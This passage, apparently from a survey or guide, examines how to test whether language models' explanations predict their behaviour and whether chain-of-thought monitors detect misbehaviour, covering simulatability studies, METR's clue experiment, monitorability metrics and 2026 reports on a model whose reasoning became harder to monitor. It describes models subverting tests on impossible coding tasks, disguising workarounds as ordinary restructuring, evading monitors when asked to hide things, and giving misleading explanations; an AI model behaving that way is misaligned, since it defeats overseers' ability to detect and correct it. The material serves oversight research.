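Mayne and colleagues needed more than a million predictions to test 18 models with five AI readers, which would have been nearly impossible to collect from people. But a result from AI readers applies to human overseers only if both respond to explanations in similar ways.

In Hong and Roth's study, the weaker of the two AI readers made the same predictions as people in 60.1% of cases without explanations and 59.1% with them. The stronger reader averaged about 57% both with and without them. These rates are not far above chance. If the AI and the people each say "yes" half the time, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, so 60% agreement is a Cohen's kappa of only 0.2.

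Chen and colleagues found much better agreement. On yes-or-no questions, kappa was 0.49 between GPT-4 and people and 0.50 between two people. The weaker GPT-3 reached 0.34. On the task of choosing a reply, where GPT-4 stood in for people, GPT-3's kappa was 0.06.

Chen and colleagues asked readers whether an explanation implies a particular answer, which tests how they interpret a text. Hong and Roth asked readers to predict what a model would do, with or without an explanation. An AI reader may interpret explanations much as people do but have different expectations of another model, so a good result on the first task does not validate it for the second.

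### Answers in free text

*Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (Limpijankit, Chen and colleagues, 2025) checks whether a free-text answer contains the points that the explanation would lead a reader to expect, since no reader can predict the exact wording. For example, if a model explains that its summaries include the key event, its summary of another article, about the opening ceremony of the 2024 Paris Olympics, should mention the ceremony.

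1. A model writes an output and explains it.
2. GPT-4 Turbo splits the explanation into separate points, such as "key event" and "relevant quotes".
3. GPT-4 Turbo also writes new inputs to which the explanation should apply.
4. The researchers keep a new input only if all the points appear in it.
5. They run the model on that input. Precision is the share of the points that appear in its output.

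Medical advice needs an extra step because the patient's question and the answer contain different points. GPT-4 Turbo sorts the points into details about the patient, which must appear in the new question, and suggestions, which must appear in the new advice.

Students without medical training checked the results for GPT-4 Turbo's own explanations:

| | News summaries | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
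| Explanations split correctly | 96% | 57% |
| New inputs containing every point | 74 of 76 | 52 of 90 |
| Precision, chain of thought | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Precision, post-hoc | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Agreement between people (kappa) | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Agreement between people and GPT-4 Turbo (kappa) | 0.61 | 0.65 |

A larger run used GPT-4 Turbo as the checker and covered Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. Precision ranged from 0.66 to 0.93 for summaries and from 0.46 to 0.66 for medical advice.

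An example from Limpijankit and colleagues suggests why advice is harder to predict. A model might tell someone with chest pain during exercise to train less intensely. If the person adds that they just started taking a high-caffeine supplement, the model may instead tell them to stop taking it. The new question still contains every detail in the original explanation, so it stays in the test, but the added detail changes the advice. Errors in splitting the explanations also make the medical scores less reliable.

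The test by Limpijankit and colleagues has no round without explanations, so it cannot support their conclusion that explanations help users predict summaries better. Almost anyone would expect a news summary to mention the key event, so a precision of 0.89 may reflect what readers know about summaries in general. The method also ignores anything in the output that the explanation gave no reason to expect, so a summary long enough to mention everything would score perfectly.

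Researchers could easily add a baseline. They could mix points from the explanation with other plausible points and have readers predict which will appear in the new output, first without the explanation and then with it.

### Practical rules for a test

1. **Use several readers, from more than one model family.** Mayne and colleagues' five AI readers ranked the 18 models similarly, with a Kendall's W of 0.75 (0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings). Rankings that averaged any four of the five were almost the same, at 0.95. One reader, Gemma 3 27B, seemed to find explanations from its own family more useful than the other readers did, a bias that a test with that reader alone would not have revealed.

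2. **Report accuracy without the explanation for each reader and each kind of question.** In Hong and Roth's study, a 1-point gain from a baseline of 81% mostly means that the questions were easy for that reader, not that the explanations were bad. If readers can decline to answer, the report should also give the share of questions they attempted.

3. **Check AI readers against the people who will do the work, and compare gains as well as predictions.** Hong and Roth's weaker AI reader agreed with people more often than the stronger one did, yet its average gain was about fifteen times theirs. For the heart model, physicians should make the predictions for a sample of the cases, under the same rules about declining. The sample has to be large enough for the effect that matters. If 15% of predictions change between right and wrong, a paired test needs about 470 predictions per round to have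 an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 5 points, and about 2,900 to detect a gain of 2.

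## How well current models' own explanations predict their behaviour

The planted-hint test has become less informative as models improve. In a summary of their work on the forum LessWrong, Mayne, Kang and colleagues write that Claude Opus 4 had begun to ignore such hints reliably, and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model ignores the hint, its explanation has no influence to disclose and cannot fail the test. Mayne and colleagues call this the *vanishing signal problem*. Their alternative measures how much the explanations help a reader predict the model's answers to ordinary questions, so it doesn't depend on fooling the model.

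A January 2026 study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of similar questions, 1,000 from each of seven datasets. Six datasets describe a person and call for a yes-or-no prediction: whether the person has heart disease, has diabetes, has had a recurrence of breast cancer, will leave their job soon, earns more than $50,000, or took out a term deposit at a bank. The seventh consists of dilemmas about self-driving cars. The models gave an answer, an explanation and a list of the most important factors, with either the answer or the explanation first. Five AI readers predicted each model's answer to the second question in a pair, without the explanation and then with it.

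### Results by model and by subject

Explanations from all 18 models made readers more accurate at predicting the models' behaviour, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. The normalized simulatability gain (NSG), which is the share of the possible improvement that readers achieved, ranged from 11.0% for Qwen3-0.6B to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, whose explanations reduced readers' errors by about a third.

| Family | NSG, from the smallest model to the largest | Cases where all five readers were wrong with the explanation (smallest → largest model) |
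|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 (0.6B to 32B) | 11.0%, 15.8%, 24.2%, 29.2%, 33.9%, 35.6% | 15.1% → 7.4% |
| Gemma 3 (1B to 27B) | 17.5%, 36.5%, 33.7%, 34.9% | 12.9% → 6.2% |
| GPT-5 (nano, mini, 5.2) | 32.8%, 34.3%, 34.7% | 8.4% → 7.7% |
| Claude 4.5 (Haiku, Sonnet, Opus) | 26.8%, 33.8%, 28.4% | 8.8% → 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 (Flash, Pro) | 30.8%, 28.4% | 5.8% → 7.8% |

In the Qwen family, NSG rises with each increase in model size. In the Gemma family, all of the improvement occurs between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and the proprietary models show no clear trend. Mayne and colleagues suggest that weak models explain themselves badly, but that size stops mattering past a modest level of capability.

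With explanations, readers can predict a model with a lower NSG about as well as one with a higher NSG. They correctly predicted 81.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's answers and 81.8% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Opus has the lower NSG mainly because readers could predict its answers more easily without an explanation.

Giving models more time to reason had little effect. Claude Sonnet 4.5's explanations became slightly more useful at its highest reasoning setting, and GPT-5.2's showed no trend. For the Qwen models, the only ones whose full reasoning the researchers could extract, the explanations written for users consistently gave a higher NSG than the chains of thought. These explanations averaged 135 words, against 722 for the chains of thought. The prompt had also asked the models to discuss what influenced their decision, so the explanations brought together information that a reader would otherwise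 have to find in a much longer text. For this task, at least, an overseer may lose little when a provider withholds the raw chain of thought.

The subject of the questions affected NSG more than the choice of model did. Average NSG across all the models was 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the self-driving dilemmas. On the dilemmas, all four Gemma models and the two smallest Qwen models had negative scores. Gemma 3 12B scored −30.4%, which means readers made about 30% more errors with its explanations than without them.

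Judging by the ceilings for Qwen3-32B and Gemma 3 27B, the models' inconsistency explains well under half of the remaining errors.

### How the explanations helped

Without explanations, the readers predicted too many changes. When a model gave the same answer to both questions in a pair, gpt-oss-20b predicted a different second answer 35.4% of the time without explanations and 18.2% with them. For Gemini 3 Flash, the most accurate reader, the rate fell from 17.2% to 11.8%. Part of the gain therefore came from explanations indicating that a small change to a record would not affect the answer. An instruction to predict the same answer more often might have achieved some of this gain too.

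Stronger readers gained less from the explanations. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash improved by about 5 points, while the three open-weight readers improved by 11 to 12. Normalizing narrows this difference but doesn't remove it. NSG, calculated here from the published accuracies, was about 23% with Gemini 3 Flash as the reader and 34% with Qwen3-32B. The comparison is rough because, judging by the sample sizes, the figures for the two stronger readers cover only the three GPT-5 models. It still suggests that a physician who already knows the heart model well would get less from its explanations than the average reader in the study did.

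The models also rated their confidence as high, medium or low. Explanations raised the readers' accuracy by 11.9 points when the model reported high confidence and by 4.5 points when it reported low confidence. This pattern was consistent in the proprietary models but not in the smaller open-weight ones. However, the models were right less often when highly confident (57% of the time) than in the rare cases when they reported low confidence (68%). A physician could take high confidence as a sign that the explanation will help her predict the model's behaviour, but not as a reason to accept the diagnosis.

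### Explanations that mislead every reader

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation *highly misleading* if all five readers predict wrongly after reading it. This happened in 5.8% of cases for Gemini 3 Flash and 15.1% for Qwen3-0.6B, with most of the larger models between 6% and 8%. These cases include some in which the readers were already wrong and the explanation failed to correct them, so the rates are upper limits on how often an explanation turned correct predictions into a unanimous error.

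One of these cases is the dilemma in which GPT-5.2 abandoned its stated principle once the researchers swapped the sexes. The full transcripts show that Claude Opus 4.5 did the same. GPT-5.2 had written that keeping the current course is "generally preferred over swerving", and Claude had cited a principle against actively causing harm. Each model spared the women in both versions without mentioning sex. Each model answered each version only once, so the answers cannot establish that either has a stable preference for sparing women, but they show how a reader who trusts a stated principle can predict the wrong choice.

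In another case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white female manager who had never married earned more than $50,000. It explained that her occupation was the dominant factor, and mentioned neither her race nor her marital status. It predicted the opposite for a black, divorced woman with the same job. Because the test allowed questions to differ in two features, the comparison doesn't show whether the prediction changed because of race, marital status or the combination.

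To find out which features go with such failures, the researchers calculated a *relative risk* for each one:

RR = P(misleading | feature changed) / P(misleading | feature unchanged)

In the breast cancer data, explanations were 1.83 times as likely to be highly misleading when a patient's radiation therapy changed as when it stayed the same. In the income data, this relative risk was 1.29 for occupation and 1.60 for education (the paper's main text gives about 1.4 for education), and close to 1 for race, sex and age. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the failures mostly reflect the difficulty of putting complicated considerations into words, rather than an attempt to hide social bias.

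That conclusion is plausible for the income data as a whole, but a relative risk near 1 is weak evidence that models report the influence of race honestly. If changing a person's race seldom altered the answer, explanations that left race out would seldom mislead anyone, and the average would hide the few cases where race mattered. The researchers also checked whether influential features were simply harder to explain, and found only a weak link overall. Degree of malignancy, for example, influenced the breast cancer predictions most, yet its relative risk was neutral.

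### Swapping in another model's explanation

Any sensible explanation might help readers predict a model's behaviour, regardless of its source. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer to the same question. The other model had explained only its own answer, without trying to work out why the first model answered as it did.

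An explanation from one model can mislead readers about how another will behave, even when both models made the same initial prediction. For example, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that a new saleswoman on a low salary would soon leave her job. GPT-5.2 cited her short time at the company as the strongest risk. Claude cited the combination of a low salary and a junior position for someone of her age with a degree. In a changed version of her record, she had been there longer and had a postgraduate degree. GPT-5.2 now predicted that she would stay, while Claude still predicted that she would leave. All five readers predicted each model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

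Across the whole test, the difference was much smaller. The table gives NSG for the three largest models in each family, or both models for Gemini. Its last column is the NSG with other models' explanations divided by the NSG with the model's own.

| Family | Own explanation | Another model's explanation | Published difference, in points | Share of the gain that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% | 3.0 | 91% |
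| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% | 1.7 | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% | 4.3 | 88% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% | 2.3 | 93% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% | 2.7 | 92% |

Roughly nine-tenths of the gain therefore came from text written without access to the model being explained. Again by arithmetic, a model's own explanation led to about 0.5 to 1.2 more correct predictions per 100 than a borrowed one. The difference was larger when the researchers exchanged explanations only between GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's own explanation then scored 3.4 to 8.9 points higher, depending on how much reasoning the models did, and the borrowed one kept 72% to 90% of the gain.

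All the differences are statistically significant, and Mayne and colleagues read them as evidence of privileged self-knowledge. A model's access to its own chain of thought could account for some of the advantage, but the Gemma models don't produce one and still did better with their own explanations, which the researchers take as evidence of introspection. In the LessWrong summary, they also mention the simpler possibility that models learn facts about themselves during training.

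A still simpler account requires no self-knowledge. If GPT-5.2 has learned that new employees tend to leave, it will use that to make predictions and repeat it when asked for reasons. In the runs where the explanation came first, it could also have influenced the answer. The two conditions may also not be perfectly comparable, because the formulas in the paper's appendix exclude different readers in each, which matters when the differences are this small.

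The paper's conclusion that explanations contain information "not derivable from a model's input-output behavior" is too strong for this test, because the other models never saw the explained model's answers to other questions. If another model were given a few hundred of GPT-5.2's predictions about employees, it might well detect how much weight GPT-5.2 puts on length of service. A fair test would let the other models see such answers before writing their explanations.

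The nine-tenths figure can also mislead in the other direction, by overstating how much readers gain from plausible text that has nothing to do with the explained model. The borrowed explanations came from models that had reached the same answer, and models trained on similar data may rely on many of the same factors. For example, when Claude says that age raises the risk of heart disease, it may be describing fairly accurately what another model does. To test plausibility alone, researchers could have a model that disagrees with an answer write a convincing case for it. If readers gained almost as much from that case, shared reasoning could not be the cause.

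### Faithfulness or usefulness

Mayne and colleagues present NSG as a measure of faithfulness and call a score of 1 "perfectly faithful". But an explanation that helps an observer predict the model isn't necessarily faithful, even if every faithful explanation helps. In the swap test, for example, Claude's explanation of its own answer, when used to predict GPT-5.2, gets most of the credit that GPT-5.2's own explanation gets.

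Their defence compares a model's explanation to the simple model LIME builds to imitate a network, which only has to match the network's predictions near a single input. On that view, an explanation is a compact description of behaviour, and it doesn't matter which model wrote it, so Claude's text describes GPT-5.2 well if it predicts GPT-5.2 well. This is consistent, but it gives up the stronger sense of faithfulness in the LessWrong summary, under which an explanation must "accurately describe the model's true reasoning process", because two different processes can give the same answers on every record in a dataset.

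Poché and colleagues instead write that simulatability shifts the focus of evaluation from internal faithfulness to downstream utility, a description that fits the results better. The advantage of a model's own explanation over a borrowed one is better evidence that the text contains something specific to that model, but it is still not evidence that the text describes the model's computation. Other researchers have used the measure in work on faithfulness. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) applies NSG to multiple-choice questions, with the model's step-by-step reasoning as the explanation.

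The dispute matters little in practice to a hospital that only wants to anticipate the heart model's diagnoses, since an explanation from another source would work nearly as well. It matters a great deal to an auditor who wants to know whether the model used a patient's race.

### Tests on other tasks

The gains have not carried over to every kind of question. Qwen3-8B had an NSG of 29.2% on the seven datasets, but it was one of the two Qwen models whose explanations did not help readers predict odd behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues, who ran that test, suggest that the difference in tasks may be responsible. On a patient record, the explanation has to pick out a few important fields from about a dozen, and general medical knowledge is a good guide to them. When a model makes a strange mistake because of a parameter's name, common sense helps much less, and an explanation based on it is likely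 to miss the cause.

Poché and colleagues warn that an AI reader may ignore the explanation and predict the model's answer by solving the task itself. That shortcut would have worked poorly here. The models' average accuracy was only 39% to 68% on the six datasets with known answers, so a reader that solved the tasks correctly would often have predicted the model's answers wrongly. A reader that made the same mistakes as the model could still have done well without using the explanation.

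All five readers were AI systems, and Mayne and colleagues acknowledge that none was among the strongest available. Hong and Roth's student volunteers, the closest human comparison, improved by only 2 points on a different set of questions. The datasets are also public and widely used, so some models may have been trained on them. In four explanations, Gemini 3 Pro identified the diabetes questions as coming from a well-known collection of records of Pima women.

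NSG is an average, and the researchers warn that it may not give enough assurance where a single failure would be serious. The models they tested had no clear incentive to misreport their reasons. The researchers consider it an important open question whether explanations would remain as useful if a model were trying to conceal something.

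## Testing whether a monitor can detect a behaviour from the reasoning

A reader who can predict a model's next answer may still be unable to tell whether the model misbehaved in the run it just finished. Suppose a monitor has to decide from a transcript whether the heart model copied an earlier doctor's verdict, when most transcripts contain no copying.

Detection also differs from the planted-hint test. The judge in that test is told that the hint changed the answer and only checks whether the explanation mentions it. A monitor isn't told whether there was a hint, but it can use any evidence in the text, such as a calculation that doesn't lead to the stated answer. An explanation can fail the planted-hint test and still let a monitor detect the behaviour.

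### The procedure

1. The researcher defines the behaviour in a way that lets her establish whether it occurred without reading the chain of thought. For copying, she can reverse the earlier doctor's verdict and see whether the diagnosis changes with it.
2. She collects positive cases, in which the behaviour occurred, and negative cases, in which it did not. The two groups should otherwise be as similar as possible, or the monitor may separate them by some irrelevant difference.
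3. She adjusts the monitor's instructions on some of the cases and keeps the rest, the *held-out set*, for the final test.
4. She runs the monitor on the held-out cases with the chain of thought, and again in new sessions with only the answer and any actions the model took.
5. She compares both sets of verdicts with the labels.

Three rates describe the result:

- The *true positive rate*, also called sensitivity or recall, is the share of positive cases that the monitor flags.
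- *Specificity*, or the true negative rate, is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged.
- *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are really positive. (Chen and colleagues' precision score for explanations is a different measure.)

In the invented evaluation of the heart model, the monitor caught 80 of 100 copied diagnoses and wrongly flagged 8 of the 100 others. Its true positive rate was 80%, its specificity was 92% and its precision was 91% (80 of 88 flags). Precision depends on how common the behaviour is, so the 91% applies only when half of all diagnoses are copied.

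### METR's clue experiment

In August 2025, METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* tested whether a model's chain of thought contains enough evidence for a monitor to detect a particular kind of reasoning, even if some of what the model writes there is false. METR treated the chain of thought as a scratchpad that the model works on, rather than as a report of its thinking.

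METR started from Anthropic's test, in which a model gets a question that is too hard for it and a clue that gives the answer. If the model answers correctly, it has presumably used the clue. Multiple-choice questions weaken this inference because a model can guess. METR ran Claude 3.7 Sonnet twice on 198 graduate-level science questions without clues. The model got 52 wrong the first time and answered 16 of those correctly the second time. If the second run had included a clue, the test would have counted those 16 chains of thought as unfaithful for not mentioning it.

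METR assembled 199 difficult mathematics problems whose answers are positive whole numbers. For each model, it used only the problems that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue, so a correct answer with a clue was very unlikely to be a guess.

METR also wrote 131 clues of varying difficulty. Ninety combined 15 formats, such as a grading script, with six kinds of reasoning, and the other 41 were written by hand. One clue is a record of a change to a computer program, where the answer is the length of a Latin phrase (54 characters) plus 4,002, or 4,056. Another is an email exchange with a riddle about a donkey that eats three inches of a piece of pasta and leaves eight. The pasta was originally 11 inches long, and the answer is four more than that, or 15.

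To find out which clues required written reasoning, METR showed the model each clue without the mathematics problem and told it to state the answer immediately. METR defined the model's *no-CoT credence* as the share of correct answers over 100 variations of the clue. It called a clue trivial if the credence was at least 99%, and classed it as requiring a chain of thought if the credence was at most 1%. The three clues METR took from Anthropic, including the Stanford professor's opinion, were trivial for every model tested.

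This measure addresses Bürger and colleagues' objection to the necessity argument, because it tests whether the model needs written reasoning to use the clue itself.

#### Strict and relaxed faithfulness

METR scored the chains of thought by two standards. *Strict faithfulness* requires the model to acknowledge that it used the clue. *Relaxed faithfulness* requires either that acknowledgement or every major step of the reasoning that leads from the clue to the answer. METR illustrates the difference with a clue that gives the answer as 7 + 8 × 2:

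| What the chain of thought contains | Strict | Relaxed |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes that it dreamed of multiplying 8 by 2, gets 16, adds 7 and answers 23. | No | Yes |
| The model writes that an image in the prompt seems to indicate 23. | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes that divine inspiration has given it the answer 23. | No | No |

The dream is a false explanation of where the numbers came from, but a monitor that reads the calculation can see that it is unrelated to the original problem.

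The models were unreliable by the strict standard, even on difficult clues, but they almost never failed by the relaxed standard when they needed reasoning to use the clue. METR found three plausibly unfaithful runs among 21,272 of this kind, or about one in 7,000, and it suspects that some of the three were labelling errors. OpenAI's o3 classified the runs, and METR reviewed by hand only those that o3 had flagged as unfaithful, so the count would miss any unfaithful run that o3 did not flag.

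#### The detector

For the detection test, o3 saw the mathematics problem, the chain of thought and the output, but not the original prompt or the clue. The positive cases were correct answers to problems the monitored model could not solve without help. The negative cases came from problems it had solved at least once in ten attempts, and it received no clue for them.

On the runs METR used to develop the detector's instructions, the detector caught 99.7% of clue use with a specificity of 99.95%. On held-out prompts, including some chosen to make clue use hard to spot, it caught 99.3% with a specificity of 96.2%. The false positive rate therefore rose from 0.05% to 3.8%, which METR would not have found without testing on held-out prompts.

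The detector also caught about 99% of the cases where the clue was trivial, even though the chain of thought often didn't mention it. This is probably because a correct answer to a competition problem looks suspicious when the working doesn't support it. Looking for unsupported answers would not help a monitor decide whether the heart model had used a patient's sex, because a model can easily write a complete medical argument for either diagnosis. METR also expects simple influences like this to be hard to detect, and behaviour that requires planning to be much easier to detect.

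#### Limits of the experiment

Without special prompting, the models seldom used the clues. Claude 3.7 Sonnet ignored many of them in more than 85% of runs. So METR wrote an unnatural prompt that told the model to act as a mixture of many kinds of expert, and restricted the analysis to clues that the Claude models used at least 95% of the time and the Qwen model 60% to 70% of the time. METR acknowledges that its prompts left oddities in the chains of thought, which probably made detection easier.

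The positive and negative cases also differed in difficulty. The model could not solve any of the problems in the positive cases, but it could sometimes solve those in the negative cases. A detector that judged only how hard each problem was might have separated many of them. The 99.3% is good evidence that clue use was detectable, but measuring how much the chain of thought contributed would require the same detector's score when given only the problem and the answer.

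METR tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4 and Qwen3 235B, all released in the first half of 2025. Its results depend on which tasks these models could do without written reasoning, and the set of tasks models can do this way has changed since.

### When the behaviour is rare

Suppose a company runs METR's detector on 10,000 transcripts, 1% of which involve the unwanted behaviour. The detector would catch about 99 of those 100. It would also wrongly flag about 376 (3.8%) of the other 9,900, so about one in five of its 475 alarms would be real.

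In general, if *p* is the share of runs that are positive:

precision = (true positive rate × *p*) / (true positive rate × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

With the rates from METR's development runs, the same 10,000 transcripts would produce about 100 true alarms and 5 false ones, for a precision of 95%. When the behaviour is rare, a small loss of specificity lowers precision far more than a small loss of sensitivity does.

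A precision of one in five can be acceptable when a person reviews the flagged transcripts. The reviewer would check 475 transcripts instead of 10,000, and the unflagged ones would probably contain a single missed case. The same precision would be a poor basis for automatically shutting down a model at every alarm.

Serious misconduct is likely to be much rarer than 1%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a simulation in which the company's newest model continued 54,218 coding tasks taken from its own staff. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of them, or 0.063%, for behaviour that a user would not expect and would strongly object to. A detector with 96.2% specificity would have raised about 2,060 false alarms on the same tasks. Even if all 34 flags were mistaken, the monitor's specificity at this level of severity was above 99.9%. The number of flags does not show how many serious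 cases the monitor missed.

### A common set of tests

METR's detector looked for one artificial behaviour. *Monitoring Monitorability*, which Guan and colleagues at OpenAI published later in 2025, provides a broader set of tests that other developers have since used. It has three kinds of test, as Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, describe:

- *Intervention tests* change the input, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the model's behaviour changes. The monitor has to detect the influence of the change.
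- *Process tests* use problems that have only a few possible solutions, such as a proof that requires a particular theorem. The monitor has to find evidence of the route the model took.
- *Outcome-property tests* use tasks that reveal something about the model's conduct by design. If a coding task is impossible and the model's program still passes the tests, the model must have subverted them. The monitor has to find evidence of this in what it reads.

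The intervention tests need careful filtering because a model's answers vary, so some questions will seem to show an effect of the hint by chance. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which applies the tests to a new model, describes sampling 30 responses with the intervention and 30 without it. The researchers use one set of responses to select questions on which the intervention has an effect and another to calculate the score. Using the same responses for both would favour questions on which chance had exaggerated the effect.

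*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) defines the score, *g-mean²*, as the true positive rate multiplied by the specificity. METR's detector would score 0.993 × 0.962, or about 0.96. A monitor that flags everything has a true positive rate of 1 and a specificity of 0, so it scores 0. A monitor that flags a random half of all cases scores 0.25, so 0.25 should not count as partial success.

A g-mean² score describes one model paired with one monitor, so a better monitor can raise it without any change in the model. The score also doesn't account for how common the behaviour is. If METR's two rates were swapped, so that the detector caught 96.2% of clue use at 99.3% specificity, g-mean² would stay the same, but precision in the example with 10,000 transcripts would rise from 21% to 58%. A company that has to assign staff to review alarms therefore needs both rates as well as the score.

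*On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) uses another measure, taken from a benchmark called MonitorBench. Because a model would sometimes have given the hinted answer without the hint, the measure estimates the smallest share of hinted answers that are due to the hint, much as Bürger and colleagues did for facts in patient records. If that share is 75% and the monitor attributes 60% of the hinted answers to the hint, the score is 0.60/0.75 = 0.80. The correction is sensible, but the formula doesn't penalise false alarms, so a monitor that flags every run gets the maximum score of 1.

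Engels and colleagues used Guan and colleagues' tests to compare Google's DiffusionGemma with an ordinary Gemma 4 model. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it repeatedly, so more of its computation is hidden from a reader of the final text. The two models were about equally monitorable. However, the researchers had to exclude five intervention datasets because at least one of the models did not respond enough to the planted change. They also excluded the only public outcome-property dataset, because DiffusionGemma never misbehaved on it. These tests therefore suffer from the same loss of signal that led Anthropic to stop using the planted-hint test.

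### Why a monitor misses something

A monitor may score poorly because the reasoning contains no evidence of the behaviour, or because the monitor failed to use the evidence. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities mathematically.

They first consider an ideal monitor that makes the best possible use of what it sees. The *uplift* from the chain of thought is the ideal monitor's accuracy with the prompt and the reasoning, minus its accuracy with the prompt alone. It has an upper limit:

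uplift ≤ √(2 × I(Y; Z | X))

X is the prompt, Z is the chain of thought and Y is the property the monitor is looking for, such as cheating. The *mutual information* I(Y; Z | X) measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If it is 0.02 nats (one nat is about 1.4 bits), the uplift cannot exceed √0.04, or 20 percentage points. If it is zero, a monitor that knows the prompt can learn nothing more about Y from the reasoning.

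Reasoning can be informative about the model's output without being informative about the property being monitored. A chain of thought might reveal that a program will use a loop but not that it will cheat on the tests. Anwar and colleagues conclude that informative reasoning is necessary but not sufficient for monitoring, which fits Bürger and colleagues' results.

Real monitors fall short of the ideal one, and Anwar and colleagues divide their additional error into two parts:

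- The *information gap* is the monitor's failure to work out from the reasoning what the model will do. The information is in the text, but the monitor cannot extract it, perhaps because the model uses words in an unusual way.
- *Elicitation error* is the failure to judge the output correctly, even when the monitor knows what it is. The monitor may be too weak, for example, or its instructions may define cheating ambiguously.

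A developer can reduce the information gap by choosing a monitor more similar to the explained model, and the gap disappears by definition if the model monitors itself. A more capable monitor, more computing time or better instructions can reduce elicitation error. Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be larger than the information gap with current models. Li and colleagues' security study fits this expectation, since its jury already had the final answer and still judged worse than human experts.

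The baseline in this analysis sees only the prompt, but an overseer usually sees the answer too. Anwar and colleagues assume that the property depends only on the prompt and the output, so an ideal monitor with both would gain nothing from the reasoning. They acknowledge that a real monitor might still gain, because the evidence can be easier to find in the reasoning than in the output. The analysis also doesn't cover properties of the model's thinking, such as whether it realised it was being tested.

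Anwar and colleagues trained small Qwen models on tasks that had a loophole. In one, a mathematics problem counted as solved if the answer was correct or was any negative number. Some of the trained models wrote what looked like genuine reasoning and then gave an answer that used the loophole. On two of the three main tasks, the monitor's accuracy fell sharply even though the training rewarded only success at the task. Further training can therefore make a monitorability score outdated, even if nobody has trained the model against a monitor.

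### Developers' reports in late 2026

The results for newly released models are mixed. *Beam Model Technical Report* compares Beam with GLM-5.3-Flash, an open-weight model of similar size that exposes its full chain of thought. Beam matched it on the process tests and on one of the intervention tests.

OpenAI reported a decline. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) listed among the main facts about the release of GPT-6 Astra that the model's monitorability had decreased relative to its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The system card gives results on Guan and colleagues' tests, with a few additions. GPT-5.6 Sol served as the monitor, and OpenAI varied what it could see:

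| Monitor | What it sees besides the inputs | Astra's score compared with GPT-5.6 Sol's |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought only | The chain of thought | Lower at most lengths of reasoning, with a smaller difference when the reasoning is long |
| Actions only | Outputs, tool calls and their results | Higher |
| Full context | All of these | Lower at most lengths |

For both models, full-context monitors, which could read the reasoning, did substantially better than action-only monitors, so the chain of thought was still useful. The gap between the two monitors measures how useful it is, and for Astra that gap has narrowed because the full-context monitor does worse and the action-only monitor does better.

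Most of the decline comes from shorter chains of thought that leave out or weaken the evidence, including a larger number that are empty or nearly empty. On three of the tests, the difference between the models largely disappears when OpenAI compares long chains of similar length. In one of these tests, which uses impossible coding tasks, Astra's shorter chains of thought often described its workaround as ordinary restructuring of the code, while GPT-5.6 Sol more openly described bypassing a restriction.

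Two tests showed a decline even at longer lengths. In one, which uses health questions and a patient's opinion, the planted change shifted Astra's answers, but its chain of thought gave reasons that looked independent of the change. Astra's final answers still cited the change more often than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. A monitor that read only the reasoning would have missed this evidence in the answers shown to the user.

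Some of the smaller differences come from faults in the tests. OpenAI read the transcripts of a test about asking for consent and found that most apparent misses were disagreements between the monitor and the grader. One of Astra's advantages on that test depended on two errors with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI leaves out outcome-property results with fewer than three positive cases, which is a very low threshold for comparing models.

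A more basic problem is that Astra can do much more than earlier models with its reasoning switched off. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task a model can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. METR's relaxed standard held almost without exception when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, but a model like Astra will need written reasoning for fewer behaviours.

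OpenAI released Astra because other evaluations indicated that it misbehaves less. In the simulated coding tasks, Astra received 53% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. But a monitor produced those flags, so the count could also be lower because the monitor missed more of Astra's misbehaviour. The higher action-only scores make this less likely for conspicuous misconduct such as deleting a user's data, which a monitor can detect without the model's reasoning. It is harder to rule out when a model deliberately underperforms, because the result can look like an honest mistake.

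All these comparisons come from tests in which nobody asked the model to hide anything. When OpenAI asked models to hide something, Astra evaded detection more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, though apparently only on tasks that Astra could do without written reasoning.

According to Fortune (2026), several outside safety experts were alarmed by reports that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs its layers repeatedly before it writes the next piece of text. They worried mainly that competitors would adopt and extend the technique until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability. OpenAI writes that a similar decline in future generations would soon make it much less confident that it could detect many kinds of misconduct. It is investigating alternatives, including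 monitors that read a model's activations instead of its text.

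## Testing whether people catch errors or trust too much

A physician who receives the heart model's diagnosis has to decide whether to accept it. An explanation could help her reject a wrong diagnosis or persuade her to accept it. Accepting a wrong output is *overreliance*, and rejecting a right one is *underreliance*. Simulatability scores and monitors' detection rates measure neither, so researchers have to count the mistakes people make when they judge outputs.

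### Designing the test

1. The researcher collects outputs whose correctness she can establish independently, and makes sure that some are wrong. If every diagnosis in the test is right, a physician who accepts everything gets a perfect score.
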